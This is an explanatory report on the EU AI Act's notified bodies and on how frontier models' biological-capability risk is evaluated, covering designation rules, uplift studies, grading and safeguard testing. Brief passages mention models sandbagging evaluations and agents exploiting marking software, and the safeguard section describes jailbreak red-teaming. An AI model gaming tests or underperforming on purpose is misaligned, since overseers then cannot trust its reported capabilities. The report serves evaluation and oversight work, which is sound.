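# Notified bodies and frontier AI models: who could credibly assess biological-capability risk

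## What notified bodies do and where frontier models stand in EU law

A notified body is an independent organisation that checks products against legal requirements before they go on sale in the European Union. A member state examines the organisation, designates it, and notifies it to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states, hence the name. Notified bodies check products such as lifts, pacemakers and gas boilers. Most are private testing and certification companies, and the manufacturer pays their fees.

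The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, also gives notified bodies some work in artificial intelligence. Chapter III covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, and some of these need a notified body's certificate. Chapter V covers what the Act calls general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. Notified bodies have no role under Chapter V, even though these models, especially the most capable at any given time (frontier models), could help someone cause serious harm with biological agents or toxins. A company that releases a frontier model must assess that risk, but it does not need a certificate to put the model on the market.

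### Conformity assessment, starting with a toy

Under EU toy law, a child's ride-on electric car must not catch fire easily, shed small parts that a child could choke on, or contain certain chemicals. Before selling the car, the manufacturer has to show that it meets these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. The manufacturer tests the car or pays a laboratory to do so, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the car.

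Toy law lets the manufacturer do all of this itself if harmonised standards cover every hazard of the car and it has followed them in full. Once the Commission has cited these European technical standards in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows them is presumed to meet the law. If no standard covers a hazard, or the manufacturer has departed from the standard, it must submit a sample and the technical file to a notified body, which can grant or refuse a certificate. The CE mark on the box is the same whether or not a notified body was involved.

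Under self-assessment, a national authority can still take an unsafe toy off the shelves, but only after it has gone on sale. Under third-party assessment, a notified body can refuse to certify the toy before then. Legislators and standards committees have already set most of the safety requirements, and the notified body checks the toy against them.

The AI Act extends this arrangement to software. Article 3, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk AI system fulfils the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The definition does not cover general-purpose models as such,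 which is one reason notified bodies have no role under Chapter V.

When a notified body does examine an AI system, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to assess the quality management system under which the provider designs, develops and tests its AI, and the AI system's technical documentation. In the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The notified body then monitors the quality management system. Its certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four for other high-risk systems.

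### When Article 43 brings in a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems will never be assessed by a notified body. The Act can class a system as high-risk because of a sensitive use listed in Annex III or because of its connection to a product already covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I. Article 43 sets the form of assessment for each route.

Annex III covers eight areas. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples including software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people's credit. Mistakes in these systems can seriously harm people, but the provider assesses the system itself, which the Act calls internal control. Biometrics is the only area where a notified body may do the assessment. According to the summary on the Commission's web page *Article 43*, a provider of a biometric system may choose between internal control and a notified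 body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. If it has not fully applied them, or none exist, it must use a notified body. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities or an EU institution will use the system, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the third paragraph of Article 43 of the Act, which covers AI in regulated products, with effect from 27 July 2026. The provider now follows the assessment procedure set by the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. If that law requires a notified body, the notified body also checks the AI. If it lets a manufacturer that has applied harmonised standards assess itself, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it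 has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

The full high-risk rules apply directly to products including toys, radio equipment and medical devices, according to a legal update on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings. Suppose the toy car has software that brakes before it hits an obstacle, and that this makes it a high-risk AI system. Software that only plays songs would not, because the Omnibus excludes functions that serve only convenience or user assistance and endanger nobody if they fail. The manufacturer can assess the car itself only if there is a complete set of standards for the toy and another for the AI. The European standards organisations missed deadlines for the AI standards in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised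 standard, on quality management. Unless the others or common specifications arrive before the rules apply, a notified body will have to assess the car.

Under Article 43(6), the Commission may also widen the notified bodies' remit without new legislation by requiring their involvement in the other seven areas of Annex III. It must first consider, among other things, whether the bodies have the capacity for it. This power covers only high-risk systems. The European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) would have to amend the Act to bring general-purpose models under the same procedure.

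### Systems and models

Much of the law depends on the distinction between a system and a model. A model is the trained core, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is what someone uses, and it consists of one or more models together with an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps access to other software. One company's language model may be part of several different systems, such as a chatbot, a CV-sorting service and a tool for drafting contracts.

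Chapter III classifies systems largely by the purpose their providers intend, and its tests are based on that purpose. An assessor of the CV-sorting service has to check whether it sorts CVs accurately and whether a person can overrule it, but the procedure gives no one a reason to check whether the underlying model can also answer questions about virology. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and the biological concern is about a use its developer does not intend.

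The Omnibus brings notified bodies a little closer to frontier developers. If a developer builds an emotion-recognition system on its own model, the new Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, responsible for the third-party assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, which would examine only the system, not the underlying model, against the requirements of Chapter III. Similarly, the European Union's new list of the types of AI for which a state can designate a notified body includes a code for generative systems built on general-purpose models but none for the models themselves.

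### What Chapter V demands of the developer

Chapter V sets heavier duties for models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The definition in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text includes foreseeable harm to public health and public security that can spread across the value chain. Because this risk cannot be measured directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

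A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, slightly over the line. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. As a sign of biological danger the number is crude. It measures how much computing went into the training and tells a regulator nothing about what the model learned. A small model that a laboratory trained only on biological data could be worrying and stay far below the threshold, or fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model altogether.

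Article 55 puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk (Springlex's online copy, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). First, they must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. Second, they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. Third, they must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Fourth, they must keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

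These duties don't mention biological risk explicitly, but the Code of Practice does. Providers can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It lists four risks that signatories must always assess for such a model: that it could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't skip the biological assessment, even if its own analysis found nothing to worry about. A provider that hasn't signed is still bound by Article 55 and has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

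The provider is the first to assess its own model. The Code expects external evaluators in some circumstances, and under Article 92 the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. Neither arrangement works like a notified body's assessment of a toy, where the manufacturer can't sell the product until it has the certificate. There are also no harmonised standards to assess general-purpose models against, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. Following the Code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that following such a standard would.

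### Biological-capability risk and uplift

Biological-capability risk is the risk that a model's abilities help someone cause serious harm with biological agents or toxins. A model adds little to this risk if it only repeats what a person could easily have found in textbooks or journals or through a search engine. Assessors therefore try to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

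As an invented example, suppose that 10 in 100 untrained people can complete a laboratory exercise with ordinary internet access, and 15 in 100 comparable people can complete it when they also have the model. The uplift is then 5 percentage points, or a 50% increase in successes. Even a high score by the model alone on a biology exam would not establish this uplift, because the exam doesn't compare people with and without the model.

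The risk also depends on who the model helps. If it lets novices do what previously took years of training, more people could attempt an attack. If it lets trained scientists do what they could not do before, the number of capable people may stay the same, but the worst they could do becomes more severe. The Code's description of the risk covers both effects, since it mentions lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact. Evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. A model that explains basic technique might greatly help a beginner but be no use to a professional. A model that suggests new designs might greatly help the professional but be no use to the beginner, who could not carry them out.

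### The timetable

Chapter V, which governs frontier models and gives notified bodies no role, has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce it, with fines, since 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules, under which notified bodies would assess AI systems, do not apply yet. The European Union used the Omnibus to postpone them because standards and national authorities were both late. The starting date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including biometrics, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

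There are four main options for who should assess biological-capability risk. Legislators could extend the notified-body system to frontier models, with requirements and designation rules written for them. Developers could contract outside specialists to test their models. Public authorities could run the tests, through either the AI Office and the experts it appoints or national institutes. Or a regulator could license auditors to check the developer's procedures, records and grounds for its safety claims, leaving most of the biological testing to others.

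## How a body becomes a notified body under the AI Act

An organisation that wants to certify AI systems must persuade a member state that it is competent and independent. The Commission and the other member states then have a short time to object. Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act set out this procedure. They have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before the first high-risk rules take effect, so states have time to designate certifiers before providers need certificates.

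### Applying to a national authority

Each member state must set up at least one notifying authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 28* page, this authority assesses applicants, designates those that qualify and monitors them afterwards. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which checks the competence of laboratories and certifiers in that country. The people who decide on an application can't be the people who assessed it, and the authority may not sell consultancy or do conformity assessments itself. Its staff need expertise, "where applicable", in fields such as information technology, AI and law. This list isn't exhaustive, but an authority doesn't have to employ a biologist, and without one it would struggle to judge the competence of an applicant's biologists.

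Germany planned to use its existing authorities. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, says on its *Notification* page that the authorities for products such as medical devices and radio equipment take on the AI work in their own fields unless the government or legislature decides otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur itself handles radio equipment.

The applicant files its application with the authority of the state where it has its legal seat. According to the European Commission's *Article 29* page, the application describes the assessment work the applicant wants to do, the modules it would use and the types of AI system it claims competence to assess. A module is one of the standard procedures of EU product law, such as examining a sample of the product or auditing the manufacturer's quality system.

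Since July 2026 the applicant has had to describe the types of AI with codes from Annex XIV, which the European Union added through the Omnibus. Eleven codes stand for product laws, from toys to in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), and three for biometric systems. Eight more describe the technology, such as machine learning on text or generative AI. A body that wanted to assess the toy car whose software brakes before it hits an obstacle would presumably choose AIP 0102, the code for toys, and, if the software uses camera images, AIH 0204, the code for machine learning on images and video.

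The applicant must also show that it meets the requirements of Article 31. If it has an accreditation certificate, it attaches the certificate. If not, it must give the authority enough documents to verify and monitor its compliance.

### Notification, objections and withdrawal

An authority that is satisfied with an applicant enters it in NANDO, the Commission's electronic notification tool, with full details of what it may assess. Under Article 30, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the notification includes an accreditation certificate, and two months if it rests on other documents. The authority must show them those documents and its arrangements for monitoring the body. The longer period makes sense because the other states then have to judge the evidence themselves.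 The body can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults the states concerned and the applicant, and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

A notified body that wants to cover another type of AI must repeat the application and notification process, according to the copy of Article 36 published by Better Regulation, an online legal service. A body that plans to close must warn the authority and its clients at least a year ahead. Its certificates may remain valid for nine months after it closes if another notified body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems they cover.

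If an authority has good reason to think that a body no longer qualifies, it must investigate and hear the body's side. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, the authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. A national authority might hesitate to do this to a company from its own country, so the Commission can also act. Under *Article 37*, it can ask the member state to correct the problem and, if the state doesn't, withdraw the designation on its own authority. The Commission can also end a delegation with immediate effect if a notified body working on its behalf under the new Article 75(1e) does inadequate work.

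### What Article 31 requires

The first of Article 31's twelve paragraphs requires a notified body to be a legal person established under the law of a member state (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 31 Requirements Relating to Notified Bodies*). A research consortium with no legal identity of its own could not apply, nor could a company registered only in California.

The body needs adequate resources, quality management and cybersecurity (paragraph 2), and its structure must give people confidence in its results (paragraph 3). Its procedures must take account of the provider's size and sector and the complexity of the AI system (paragraph 8).

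The rules on independence are stricter. Paragraph 4 requires the body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the provider's competitors. An AI company's subsidiary therefore could not certify a rival's product. Paragraph 5 bars the body, its top management and its assessment staff from direct involvement in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. It also bars them from anything that might compromise their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The body can tell a provider that its documentation falls short, but it can't sell the provider advice on fixing it. Paragraph 6 requires the body to document how it protects its impartiality. These rules still allow the provider to pay the body for the assessment.

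Paragraph 7 requires written confidentiality procedures that bind the body's staff, committees, subsidiaries and subcontractors. Staff must keep secret whatever they learn in their work, except from the notifying authorities of the state where they do that work. The article does not require security vetting or set special handling rules for dangerous information. Paragraph 9 requires liability insurance, unless the state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment.

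Under paragraphs 10 and 11, the body must have "the requisite competence in the specific field", whether it does the work itself or has others do it. It must also have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available. Paragraph 11 requires these staff to know about the relevant types of AI systems, data and data computing, and the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2. It does not list biology or any other science in which an AI system might be used.

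The phrase "the specific field" may require assessors to know some biology, but only to check that a system does its intended job. If an AI system reads genetic sequences to diagnose infections, the field is diagnostics, and its assessors need to know enough about infections to check the diagnoses. Section 2 gives them no reason to ask about biological misuse, so a body could meet paragraph 11 in full without employing anyone able to judge that risk.

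Paragraph 12 requires notified bodies to coordinate with one another and to keep up with the relevant standards, by taking part in the European standardisation organisations or by other means.

### What accreditation adds

Accreditation is optional under the AI Act, but it shortens the period for objections by about six weeks and gives the authority an expert opinion to rely on. Under Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which acts as a public authority and may not operate for profit. It examines an organisation's staff, methods and records, accredits it for a defined set of tasks, and checks from time to time that it still qualifies. The accreditation bodies review one another through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation, as the German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung* describes.

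The accreditation bodies mostly work with the ISO/IEC 17000 series, a family of international standards for organisations that test, inspect and certify. ISO/IEC 17025 covers laboratories. A laboratory has to show, among other things, that its methods suit their purpose, that it has estimated the uncertainty of its measurements and that it monitors its results, for instance by comparing them with those of other laboratories. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 those that certify management systems. Accreditation applies only within a defined scope, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in paint can't use that accreditation to vouch for its measurements of lead in drinking water.

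ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for auditors who check a company's AI policies, responsibilities and risk procedures against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 what these auditors must know about AI and how they must plan and run the audit. Experience with such audits would help a notified body, because half of its work under Annex VII concerns the provider's quality management system. But an auditor can find a company's procedure for testing its models sound without testing a model, so meeting ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't show that an organisation knows how to measure biological capability.

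### The 2026 shortcuts for existing certifiers

Many likely applicants are already notified bodies for products such as medical devices. Since July 2026, an applicant has been able to submit a single application and go through a unified assessment under both the product's own law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for it. A body that works under several of these product laws applies only once for the AI Act, and its designation then covers AI in all of those products. It still has to meet all the requirements of each law, but it doesn't have to prove the same things twice.

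Existing bodies may also assess the AI in the products they certify before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that their original notification included a check against paragraphs 4, 5, 10 and 11 of Article 31, on independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. A recital to the Omnibus describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply on 2 August 2028. A body that applied just before the deadline, to an authority with a backlog, could have clients waiting and no power to certify their AI.

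These shortcuts help companies that are already designated to check products such as lifts, toys or pacemakers. An organisation that tests only AI models has no such designation, so it would have to go through the ordinary procedure.

### Certifiers from outside the EU

A certifier established outside the EU can do a notified body's work only if its country has concluded an agreement with the Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, it must also meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127, included in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, links this rule to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The aim is mutual recognition of competent certifiers' results, wherever the certifiers are based.

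A private company outside the EU can also set up a subsidiary in a member state and apply from there. BSI, the British standards and certification organisation, has a Dutch subsidiary that certifies products for the EU market. A foreign government body could hardly do the same. To become a notified body, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests frontier models, would probably first need an agreement between the UK and the EU.

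### How many bodies hold a designation

Probably very few bodies, and possibly none, had been designated under the AI Act by mid-2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 35* page, the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of designated bodies and the activities each may carry out. This list is part of the NANDO database. Company announcements are a poor substitute because they tend to blur the difference between accreditation and designation.

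DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first to be accredited under the AI Act, by the Dutch Accreditation Council. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. Both accreditations cover remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Accreditation is only evidence for a body to present to a notifying authority, although DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on these systems. Neither company said that it had been designated.

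After Parliament and the Council agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argued that designation could begin only once the EU and the member states had adopted implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. Team-NB has an interest here, since its members would do the work and it was objecting that the transition period was too short. Its forecast may also be too pessimistic for biometrics, where the Dutch council had already started granting accreditation. But when the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it admitted delays in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies. It also planned guidelines on the competences these bodies need and how states should designate them, which suggests that applicants and authorities were still unsure what to do.

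### A biosecurity laboratory applies

Suppose a biosecurity laboratory in Belgium wants to become a notified body so that it can certify frontier models. It has 30 employees, most of them microbiologists. Developers pay it to test their models, and it sometimes advises them on making the models safer. It asks the models questions its scientists have written, and it measures uplift by setting volunteers laboratory tasks. The table shows how it would fare with each part of the application.

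| Part of the application | What the laboratory could show |
|---|---|
| Legal person in a member state | It is a Belgian company |
| Independence, no consultancy | It would have to stop advising developers, and perhaps end other contracts with them |
| Confidentiality and cybersecurity | It already handles sensitive biological information under strict rules |
| Liability insurance | It could buy a policy if an insurer were willing to cover the work |
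| Staff who know AI systems, data and Section 2 | It would have to hire AI engineers and a specialist in the Act |
| Accreditation certificate or other documents | It has no certificate yet, but could submit documents |
| Assessment activities and modules | The Act contains no procedure for certifying a model |
| Types of AI system | Annex XIV has no code for general-purpose models or biological risk |

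The laboratory could fix most of these problems by spending money or giving up clients, but it can do nothing about those in the last two rows. Its biologists are the main reason anyone would want its opinion on a frontier model, yet they don't help it meet paragraph 11.

The laboratory might try the nearest code, AIH 0301, for generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models. But this code describes only a technology, so the laboratory would also need a code for a product or a biometric use before it could certify anything. If it chose emotion recognition, the authority would examine whether it could assess software that infers people's feelings from their faces or voices, and its 25 microbiologists would not have the relevant expertise. Even if it succeeded, it could certify emotion-recognition systems but would gain no power over frontier models.

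In vitro diagnostics (AIP 0112) would suit the staff better, because they could use their knowledge of microbes to check AI that identifies infections in patients' samples. The laboratory would then also need a designation under the diagnostics law. Its work under this code would be limited to checking whether diagnostic tests give patients the right result.

The laboratory could also work for a notified body instead of becoming one. Article 33 allows a notified body to subcontract specific tasks if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the requirements of Article 31, but the notified body remains fully responsible for the result. TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, has announced a looser arrangement, a partnership with QuantPi, which tests how AI systems behave and calculates how confident one can be in the results. QuantPi runs a quality management system "aligned" with ISO/IEC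 17025, which is a weaker claim than accreditation. Its chief executive says a notified body for machinery has formally recognised the company's evidence.

The biosecurity laboratory could supply test results in the same way. But paragraph 11 requires the notified body to have enough internal competence to evaluate outside work, so it would need at least a few people who understand the biology. Even then, it would have no reason to order the tests when assessing a high-risk system under Section 2.

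The Commission can add codes to Annex XIV by a delegated act, which is faster than full legislation. A new code for systems that answer advanced biology questions would give a laboratory a relevant code to list in its application. But developers would not have to submit their models to it for assessment, because Chapter V does not require a certificate before a model is sold.

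## What a biological-capability assessment involves and who is qualified to do it

Suppose the Belgian laboratory gives up on becoming a notified body and takes a contract from a developer instead. The developer wants to know, before releasing a new frontier model, whether the model could help someone cause serious biological harm. The laboratory has to decide what kind of harm to look for, test the model, compare its performance with people's, check the safeguards and write a report. Its microbiologists can do some of these tasks very well but can hardly do others.

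### The harm scenario and the threshold

The team starts by describing a harm scenario: who the attacker is, what they already know, how much time and money they have, and where they would need help. If the attacker is a novice, the team should test whether the model can teach practical laboratory skills. If the attacker is a trained scientist, the team should test whether the model can improve on a professional's designs.

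Writing a plausible scenario takes some knowledge of past weapons programmes and attacks, including why they failed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents (models that use software to carry out multi-step work), recommends drawing on historical attempts and what new technology might allow. A former biodefence official may know the history, but a working virologist is more likely to know which steps look easy on paper and take months to learn.

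The team then needs a threshold, the level of ability that calls for more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, most companies ask whether the model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Some add a threshold for experts. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

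The companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means, or on which resources to compare their models with. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose 10% of novices can do a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's tools, and 25% with the new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points against the old baseline and 5 against the current one. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from overlooking a large increase that built up in small steps, while a current baseline shows what the new model adds.

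A model that crosses the threshold may still not make an attack likely, because the attacker would also need materials and somewhere to work. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats the threshold mainly as a trigger for further assessment or safeguards.

### The main kinds of test and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy sorts biological evaluations by method and by domain. There are three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to any model. In a red-team exercise, people probe the model freely, as an attacker might. A controlled study compares people who have the model with people who don't. The four domains are scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the automation of research or weapons development.

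Knowledge questions are the cheapest test to run because a computer can put hundreds of multiple-choice questions to a model and mark the answers. Most of the cost is paying specialists to write the questions and check the answer key. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, that such questions can contain errors, or clues that let a model pick the right option without understanding it.

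Benchmark questions also stop being useful for comparing new models once all of them answer correctly. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. An assessment team therefore needs someone who can tell which questions are still informative, and specialists to replace the rest.

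Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask why. They are meant to test tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. An experienced baker, for example, knows which of a cookbook's ten reasons for a collapsed loaf to check first. Writing good troubleshooting questions takes people who have done the work themselves, so the Belgian microbiologists are most useful here.

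For agent tasks, evaluators give the model software and a goal and let it work through the steps. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialist biological software, and found that they could at least get started. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises the prospect of agents coordinating several such tools across a whole research workflow. These tests need little or no laboratory space, but they need software engineers, computing power and an isolated environment for the agent. The AI Office sought contractors to help it assess risks through the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender. One of the tender's six lots was for the software, cloud support and methods that agent testing requires.

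Expert red-teaming mainly requires the time of a small number of specialists, who can follow up a worrying answer in a way that a fixed questionnaire can't. This freedom also means that two experts may explore different things and reach different conclusions, so the results are harder to compare between models.

Human uplift studies cost the most because they measure what people can do with the model's help. Some take place entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a science background, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming skills did the coding and agent tasks, typically one each.

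A laboratory study is much larger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. If everyone had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, the trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time, as well as laboratory space, equipment, training and supervision.

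Few evaluators could repeat this for every model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's safety framework lists biological laboratory studies among the resource-intensive "deep dives" that check the findings of less demanding tests. The Commission's tender likewise includes red-teaming and uplift studies among the services the Commission can order on demand. Time is also a problem, because the laboratory sessions in this trial alone took about twice the 20 business days that the Code of Practice gives as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations.

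### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation, the technical work of drawing out a model's full ability, can decide the result of a test. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, evaluators must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. They may have to write better prompts, give the model more computing time, connect it to tools or train it further. They must also guard against sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

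An evaluator who looks only at the final score can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that the score is too high if the agent found the answers or exploited the marking software, and too low if a tool was missing, the instructions conflicted or the model refused unnecessarily.

Engineers and microbiologists have to work together on an assessment. Suppose the Belgian laboratory runs an agent task 100 times and the agent succeeds in 30. An engineer reads the logs and finds that in 40 of the failed runs a program never started, so the agent succeeded in 30 of 60 valid runs, or 50%. A microbiologist might not have known where to look for the fault, but the engineer might not notice that some of the 30 "successes" would be useless in a laboratory.

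Outside evaluators often have to assess a model with limited access to it and little time (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*).

### Grading the answers and comparing the model with people

Open-ended answers need a grader who knows the subject. Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use another AI model as the grader. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried this on instructions for common laboratory procedures and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

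Human graders disagree as well, and a competent team measures by how much. Suppose two experts each pass or fail 100 answers and agree on 80. If each of them passes half of the answers, they would agree on about 50 by chance alone. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

The graders agreed 80% of the time, which amounts to only 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Their disagreements may come from a careless grader, a vague marking scheme or a question on which experts differ, and it takes a subject expert to find out which.

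Evaluators also need a human baseline to interpret the model's score. A score of 60% is more concerning if virologists get 40% than if first-year students get 90%. Evaluators have to recruit suitable people, give them enough time and the right resources, and pay them enough to try hard. Bored participants will do badly, which will make the model look more dangerous than it is.

An uplift study needs a statistician before it starts. Take the invented example from the beginning of this report, in which 10 of 100 people completed an exercise without the model and 15 of 100 with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no uplift at all and also with the success rate more than doubling. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual significance level, each group would need about

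(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

people. A biologist who planned the study without this calculation could spend a whole summer on it and learn very little.

Studies with volunteers normally also need approval from an ethics committee, and laboratory studies need someone responsible for biosafety. An organisation that has never run either kind of study will find it hard to start in the weeks before a model's release.

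### Testing the safeguards

Evaluators run many capability tests on a version of the model without its safeguards, to see what it could do if someone bypassed them. They then test the version that customers will use. The Code requires them to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether people have circumvented them, and how likely they are to become more or less effective.

How much the safeguards matter depends on the developer's argument for release. If the developer claims that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, the safeguards are a second line of defence. If it accepts that the model could help an attacker but says that the safeguards will stop misuse, the argument depends on them. The Code therefore requires more thorough testing the more a developer relies on its safeguards.

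The work takes people who are good at getting models to misbehave, for example through jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a refusal. They don't need to be biologists, but a biologist has to judge whether the output is dangerous. The team also can't assume that the version without safeguards is always more capable. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 model scored higher with its safeguards than without them in two chemical and biological tests, and they recommend testing both versions.

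### What a competent report contains

The laboratory now has to explain what its results mean. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* warns that how evaluators define, run, score and document a test affects what the results imply about risk, and that these choices often go unstated. STREAM is an attempt to get evaluators to report them. McCaslin and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that evaluate models, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

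To do well, the Belgian laboratory would have to connect each test to a harm scenario and say which scores would show that the model has or lacks the relevant ability. It would describe the questions, marking scheme and graders, and state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on and how it drew out the model's abilities. It would give average and, where relevant, best scores, with their statistical uncertainty, and the results of any runs under different conditions. It would also describe the people it compared the model with, or explain why there were none.

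The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding. The laboratory and the developer would have to state their conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, whether anyone disagreed, how much the model might improve in the next three to six months, and how long the developer's safety team had to consider the results before release. Ideally, they would have filed their interpretation of possible scores with a credible outsider before testing began.

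Stating before a test what each result would mean makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome one. For example, a laboratory might give the model an easy quiz and state in advance that a score below that of untrained people will count as strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would show only that more testing is needed, because answering easy questions takes much less ability than guiding someone through an experiment.

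Under STREAM, a model report can leave out details that might help an attacker, provided that an independent third party confirms having seen them. But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a bad test could still score well. It also deals mainly with benchmarks, and describes itself as insufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies.

### Skills and evidence of them

The table sets out what each step requires and what someone hiring an evaluator might look for.

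| Step | Skill | Evidence of the skill |
|---|---|---|
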